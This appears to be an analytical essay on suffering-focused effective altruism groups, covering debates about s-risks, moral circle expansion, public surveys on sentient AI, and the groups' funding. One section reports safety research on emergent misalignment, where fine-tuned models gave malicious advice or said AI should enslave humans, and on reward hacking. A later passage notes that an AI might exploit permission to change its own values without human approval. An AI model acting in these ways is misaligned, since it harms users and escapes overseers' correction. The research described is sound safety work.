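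Jonas Vollmer, the EAF's co-executive director in 2019, repeated this at the question session. He said that most suffering-focused effective altruists he knew accepted that there is a small chance of a future optimised for happiness, and that on many moral views this vast payoff dominates the expected value. He concluded that most of the disagreement was moral. Baumann thought both kinds of disagreement mattered but guessed that the moral kind was bigger. He said that someone with his own forecasts and MacAskill's values would probably not make s-risks a top priority.

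These are two insiders' impressions, and Vollmer had helped write guidelines intended to discourage pessimism. Values and forecasts are also hard to separate, because happiness and suffering have no natural unit. Someone who thinks the worst agony is a thousand times as intense as the greatest joy can include that factor in either S or N. Reese's belief that the badness of the worst dystopia would far exceed the goodness of the best utopia could also go in either.

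Still, the distinction affects what could change a person's mind. If new evidence raised H/S from 1 to 100, Reese would have a strong reason to prevent extinction, but someone whose N is 500 would still consider the future bad.

A person can also prioritise s-risks while expecting the future to be good overall. If happiness (H) is 1,000, suffering (S) is 10 and the weight on suffering (N) is 50, the future is worth 500. Removing 5 units of suffering gains 250, while adding 100 units of happiness gains 100. Baumann made the general point that a fairly high but finite weight on suffering can be enough to prioritise s-risks.

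Some people think no finite weight is enough for the worst suffering. In a Facebook poll, Baumann and Vinding had both answered that no amount of happiness could make up for a day of drowning in lava, although Baumann thought he would have answered differently if it lasted only a minute. Vollmer objected that some suffering-focused views imply that most happy people would be better off dead if they face even a small chance of severe suffering. Baumann agreed that this was a problem for some versions. Other versions avoid it, for example by valuing the happiness of people who already exist while denying any duty to create more happy people.

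### Anthis and Paez on moral circle expansion

Reese, by now called Jacy Reese Anthis, set out SI's case again with the philosopher Eze Paez in *Moral circle expansion*, published in the journal *Futures*. Anthis and Paez (2021) say that a community's moral circle has expanded since an earlier time if and only if some entities that then received less than full moral consideration now receive more. They count individuals rather than groups, because otherwise a society that excluded one group of 1,000 and admitted two groups of 100 would seem to have widened its circle. People can agree that an expansion has happened under this definition and still call it a mistake.

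They also distinguish the moral circle people say they have from the one their choices imply. In some societies attitudes towards animals have improved, yet more than 100 billion animals live on factory farms.

Like Reese in 2018, Anthis and Paez fear that people could come to treat sentient programs as they now treat farmed animals. They argue that a wider moral circle would make this less likely, and that concern for farmed animals may be a gateway to concern for sentient programs. They cite anti-slavery campaigners such as William Wilberforce, who also helped found an animal protection society, and psychological studies that link prejudice against other humans to prejudice against animals. This shows that concern for other humans and concern for animals often occur in the same people. It is much weaker evidence that persuading people to care about chickens would later help computer programs,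 a claim on which SI's focus on farming depended heavily.

They consider the objection that a community might expand its circle too far and spend limited resources on things that do not matter instead of things that do. They reply that people should weigh each moral theory by how likely they think it is to be right, and that this favours giving some consideration to all sentient beings. They add that wrongful exclusion has been far more common in history than wrongful inclusion. That record is less reassuring for digital minds, since nobody knows which programs are sentient and there could be astronomical numbers of them.

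They answer those who expect moral progress to continue anyway by arguing that the moral circle has sometimes narrowed. For example, some Roman philosophers included all animals in natural rights, while modern ones excluded animals. The circle could also stop growing before it includes digital minds. They mention Christiano's worry that rival efforts to spread values cancel out, but do not answer it directly.

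Anthis and Paez reply to optimists with a thought experiment in which you can create a world with a 99 per cent chance of lives better than any human has ever had and a 1 per cent chance of lives worse than any human has had. If the joy and the suffering are equally intense, H/S is 99, so anyone whose N is above 99 should refuse. Anthis and Paez suggest that people who would not accept a day of torture for 100 days of bliss should probably refuse too. They argue that even people who would accept should allow for the possibility that they are wrong about ethics. With this paper, Reese could base his concern on values as well as forecasts.

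The authors call CLR's technical research another promising way to reduce s-risks, but they do not discuss whether a wider moral circle could make threats worse.

### What Baumann told Sentience Institute

Harris put that question to Baumann in June 2021. Baumann took it very seriously, because in an escalating conflict someone might hurt beings precisely because others care about them. He thought giving up on moral circle expansion would be going too far, and suggested keeping the animal movement from becoming toxic or extremely controversial. That might reduce spite, but it would do little against a blackmailer who only wants resources.

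Otherwise Baumann was fairly favourable. He called moral circle expansion a plausible priority because values drive what people do with their power, and because it could help in many different futures. He said the same of improving politics. He also doubted whether advocates could achieve much and whether their gains would last for centuries, but he noted that most attempts to influence the far future have these problems. He named shaping AI, improving politics and stopping malevolent leaders as rival priorities, without ranking them.

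He thought that sentient machines were very likely possible in principle, but said that this does not mean anyone will build them, any more than it does for a skyscraper on top of Mount Everest. He saw an advantage in starting early, while few people have a financial interest in the matter and a declaration of rights might set a lasting precedent, but also a danger that clumsy advocacy could put people off. He wondered whether the term "artificial sentience" was itself a mistake, since it stresses how different these beings are from us.

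In the July episode, Baumann advised talking to academics and effective animal advocates before approaching the general public. He was undecided on whether the animal movement should take up the cause, because the movement claims to care about all sentient beings, but some people might react badly to hearing about digital minds from animal advocates. He wanted research on how to frame the subject and on what people already think about artificial beings. Harris replied that this was "music to my ears" because SI had already started that research.

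## 2021 to 2026: separate programmes on digital minds and AI

In March 2021 Jamie Harris published an essay for SI called *The Importance of Artificial Sentience*. Harris repeated SI's worry that vast numbers of digital minds could suffer, and added that a little research and outreach could achieve a lot while the field was still small. He saw no real conflict between this work and preventing extinction, apart from competition for time and money.

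By late 2022 digital minds were SI's main focus. It planned to expand the essay into a fuller case for digital minds as a neglected cause within effective altruism (Sentience Institute, 2022). It thought two events that year had made the work more urgent. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious", and Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient.

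The turn brought back some of the questions about sentience that SI had dropped in 2017. One of its 2022 papers defends "consciousness semanticism", the theory that questions such as "Is this entity conscious?" have no precise answer because the words in them are too vague. If that is right, no experiment could settle whether a program is conscious until people define the word more precisely. But most of SI's research avoided the problem by studying how people react to AI that seems to have a mind.

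### What Americans think about sentient AI

SI's largest project on the subject is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which it repeats with nationally representative samples of American adults. The researchers register their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) analysed one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 participants in total.

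In 2021, 75 per cent of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only 48 per cent agreed that they deserve a place in the moral circle. SI's researchers and users of the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted the answers, guessing too low on 18 questions about moral concern for AI and too high on 6.

Concern for AI welfare then rose significantly, as Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2025) found in the peer-reviewed version of the paper. In 2023 one in five adults believed some AI systems were already sentient, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported banning it. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years.

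Support for a ban may matter more for s-risks than support for rights, because a mind that nobody creates cannot suffer. But people could support a ban without feeling sympathy for AI. Opposition to smarter-than-human AI was almost as high, at 63 per cent, which suggests that many people were worried for themselves.

These answers may also reveal little about what people would do. Nearly half of Americans had told SI that they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, although most Americans eat meat. Questions about "sentient AI" also assume that the AI is sentient, which people would probably argue about. A company that profits from a digital worker could agree that sentient AIs deserve respect but deny that its own product is sentient.

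The 2021 wave offers some support for SI's older idea that concern for animals leads to concern for machines. People who gave more consideration to animals also tended to give more to sentient AIs, but this is only a correlation. An SI experiment with 1,520 people measured attitudes to farming, not AI. Reading about current farming practices made people slightly more opposed to animal farming than reading about an unrelated topic did. People who read about welfare reforms did not differ significantly from either group.

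For the 2024 wave, SI surveyed 1,099 adults through the polling company Ipsos and 1,510 through Prolific, a cheaper platform that many researchers use. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found substantial differences between the two samples, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex. This is awkward for much of the field, including SI, whose 2022 study of what predicts concern for AI relied on 300 people from Prolific. That study found that science-fiction fans were among the people more likely to show such concern.

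SI remains very small. Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak and Katerina Manoli were its named researchers in April 2025, and Anthis was still a co-author in 2026. In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Pauketat (2026) reported several articles based on AIMS in journals of human-computer interaction, public policy and psychology.

### How an AI might become malicious

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), meanwhile, had begun to experiment on AI systems. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people and about many kinds of characters. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines a persona as a collection of traits that tend to go together. It hypothesises that when developers train a model to be a helpful assistant, they mostly recombine personas the model has already learned. Training a model to show one trait may therefore bring out other traits that it was not trained to show.

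The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which researchers at CLR and elsewhere described in 2025 and later in *Nature*. They trained models to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. In as many as half of their answers to unrelated questions, some of these models gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer implied a bad character, which fits the persona hypothesis well.

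Even harmless training material can make a model give misaligned answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes a model that did so about 16 per cent of the time after training on unpopular tastes in music and architecture.

CLR cares about malice because a sadistic or spiteful AI could make the future worse than extinction by keeping people alive to hurt them or creating new minds to hurt. CLR's earlier experiments concentrated on conflict between AIs. The persona work also covers AIs that want to cause suffering even when there is no conflict.

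Training might accidentally produce traits such as spite. Suppose a model learns by playing games in which two players divide ten points. Every point its opponent loses is a point it gains, so "hurt the opponent" works as well as "win points". If the model learns to hurt the opponent, it might later give up one point to make someone else lose five. CLR has studied whether this happens, with grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, but had not published the results by the time of its review of the year (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

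CLR's main remedy so far is inoculation prompting. In one toy experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, but the researchers wanted the model to learn only the capitals. They added an instruction to speak Spanish before each training example, then removed it for the test. The model answered in English, in capitals, probably because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general habits. Similarly, telling a model during training to write insecure code can keep it from adopting the persona of someone who writes such code unasked.

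With this method, a later prompt that resembles the instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, and the wanted trait may become weaker. Another 2026 experiment reduced both problems by training the model on clearly safe examples under a variety of ordinary prompts.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), OpenAI and Anthropic followed up the work on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting also worked against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. This is the clearest evidence that any of these groups has influenced leading AI companies. However, the work concerns AI safety in general, and a chatbot that talks about enslaving humans is very different from a powerful AI that consistently aims to cause suffering. CLR accepts that it cannot study the future systems it worries about and that no particular path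 to catastrophe stands out. Its *Summer Update 2026* announced a narrower focus on malevolent personas, which seems sensible now that larger organisations are working on the broader problem.

### Making conflict less destructive

CLR's other main programme concerns AIs that bargain badly, whether or not they are malicious. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that each commit to demanding 60 per cent of a resource before they can see what the other has done.

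Suppose the resource is worth 100, the two sides are equally strong, and a war would destroy 60. Each would get 20 on average if they fought. But they could agree beforehand to simulate the war if bargaining fails, and to honour the result. The winner would get all 100 and nothing would be destroyed, so each side's average would rise to 50. Both can still make the same demands, so neither gives up bargaining power, and they don't have to agree on a fair split.

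Baumann's surrogate goals, such as preventing platinum spheres, are a related idea. The AI should care slightly more about preventing the spheres than about its original goal, so that blackmailers threaten to create spheres instead. It should give in to these threats exactly as often as it would have given in to the original ones, so that it keeps its bargaining power. Surrogate goals might also keep blackmailers from exploiting a wider concern for digital minds.

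Making conflict less harmful could tempt the parties to demand more. An AI that would demand only 50 if it knew in advance that its rival would refuse the agreement might, with an agreement in prospect, demand 60 whether or not the rival joins. If the rival then refuses, a real war is more likely. Researchers at CLR disagree about whether an AI must rule this out before others will trust it. The parties could also favour different safe Pareto improvements and fight over which one to use.

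DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use such agreements by default, which limits how much CLR can add. The remaining danger is that someone rules out this option too early. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody could give that approval, and the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when there is no way to consult humans. The exception would need careful wording, since an AI might exploit any permission to change its own values.

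CLR plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out these agreements, and to write practical proposals for AI companies. It held a workshop on the proposals in February 2026, but by the summer a shortage of researchers was holding the programme back.

### AI, space and common ground

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has also shifted towards AI, although Baumann doubted in 2021 that transformative AI would arrive soon. In 2026 CRS published a set of open questions on AI and space and launched an essay contest on how the governance of space could affect future suffering. CRS reasons that most sentient beings may live in the far future, some of them artificial, so the rules for expanding into space could matter enormously. It has also argued that AI could increase suffering by intensifying conflict or concentrating power, and has published essays on AI welfare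 and basic rights for AIs, topics close to SI's own. A working group on s-risks and AI governance is due to start in January 2027.

CRS still tries to persuade people who do not share its ethics. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, compares the future to a lottery in which some tickets bring suffering on a vast scale. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets. People disagree about whether to do that, but nearly everyone would like fewer of the terrible tickets.

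Like Baumann, Ajantaival wants to address conditions such as fanaticism, escalating conflict and narrow moral concern, which could contribute to many different disasters. He thinks these conditions are probably most dangerous in combination, so he would keep all of them at reasonably low levels instead of trying to eliminate one.

He also thinks this would help with motivation, because preventing s-risks is abstract, never finished, and may have no visible result even when it succeeds. People may find it easier to work on something positive, such as building cooperative institutions.

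The lottery argument depends on other things being equal, which they seldom are. A donor who thinks extinction is the greatest danger can agree that fewer terrible tickets would be better and still spend everything on preventing extinction. Almost anyone can support the broad aims on Ajantaival's list, such as cooperation and better institutions, but these aims give little guidance on what to do first. He acknowledges that there is no consensus on which are most promising.

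### People and money

CLR became independent of the EAF at the end of 2021. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page shows that the new British charity once had the EAF's name. Its trustees are Jonas Vollmer, Max Daniel, Linh Chi Nguyen, Stefan Torges and Tobias Baumann. Baumann, a founder of CRS, has been on the board since 1 December 2021. Vollmer was also on the board of Sentience Politics when it became independent in 2017.

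The EAF continued to collect donations for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). According to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), the Swiss foundation decided in 2024 to close, began liquidation and transferred money to CLR. It ceased operations in 2025.

Jesse Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025 and took an advisory role that included research. He reportedly moved to animal-welfare grantmaking that year, but this is unconfirmed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists a J. Clifton, presumably the same person, as a trustee from 6 June 2025, which suggests a continuing interest in AI conflict.

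SI's ties to the others were looser. In July 2022 it hosted the first of a planned series of calls between organisations working on digital minds, and it expected CLR and CRS to take part. But there is no known grant or joint research project between SI and the EAF, CLR or CRS since the 2017 seed grant.

The three groups also differ greatly in size. The figures below come from different years.

| Group | Staff | Spending and appeals | Named funders |
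|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute | Three named researchers in April 2025, plus Anthis | Spent $154,362 in 2022, up to November | Effective Altruism Funds, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 17 on average in 2024 | Spent £2.36 million in 2024; sought $400,000 for 2026 | Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland |
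| Center for Reducing Suffering | About three full-time in 2026 | Sought $200,000 for 2026, then $100,000 by March 2027 for new researchers | Individual donors only, as of 2025 |

In 2022, the only year with figures for both, CLR spent £1.72 million, more than ten times as much as SI. However, CLR's budget overstates how much research it did. In 2024, rent, depreciation and the cost of restoring the office it has since left came to about £1 million, more than the £857,000 it spent on staff.

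The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the clearest donor shared by SI and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), though this does not show that the two groups coordinated. The EA Forum's *Sentience Institute* page records $50,000 from the fund to SI by July 2022, along with $80,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, and CLR lists the fund among its donors. CLR's closest financial relationship is with Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit whose grantmaking CLR has advised. "Related parties", an accounting term for people and organisations with close ties to a charity, provided more than half of CLR's income in 2023 and about a fifth in 2024.

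### Is survival enough?

Some prominent longtermists have come closer to the view that the quality of the future deserves as much attention as survival. William MacAskill, who had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines in 2019, argued in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025) that there may be more to gain from improving the future than from ensuring that humanity survives. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving but would then achieve only a tenth of what it could, the expected value is 8 per cent of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10 per cent, while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 80 per cent.

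SI had argued for a "cautious longtermism" in 2022, because people should make sure the future is worth having before they colonise space. The two positions overlap, but MacAskill's example is mainly about missing out on a wonderful future, so someone can accept it and still think astronomical suffering is unlikely.

Concern for digital minds has also spread. Center for Reducing Suffering describes AI welfare as "fast becoming mainstream" and cites a 2024 paper in which Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that uncertainty about whether AI systems matter morally is a reason to start preparing now. Center for Reducing Suffering does not credit SI or the s-risk groups with the change. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now presents some of its work as useful for reducing both existential risks and s-risks. Its *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious personas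 would probably reduce both.

A more basic challenge to longtermism came from within CLR's own circle. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Clifton, DiGiovanni and two colleagues, considers how people should decide when they have no idea whether an action will make the far future better or worse. For example, a campaign for hens might clearly help hens alive today, while its effects a million years from now could go either way. Bracketing means setting aside the beings for whom one can't tell whether the action is better or worse and deciding based on the rest, which here favours the campaign. The paper concludes that bracketing favours helping beings in the near term over longtermism. Bracketing's main weakness is that it can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, though the paper argues that nobody could exploit this to make a person lose out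 step by step.

If they are right, an animal advocate would not need SI's argument about digital minds to justify helping chickens, and all three groups would have to show that they can predict something useful about the far future. Ajantaival offers a partial defence, borrowed from Vinding, that a chess player cannot foresee how a game will end but still knows that some moves are usually good. But chess players learn this by playing many games to the end, and nobody has seen how even one long-term future turns out.
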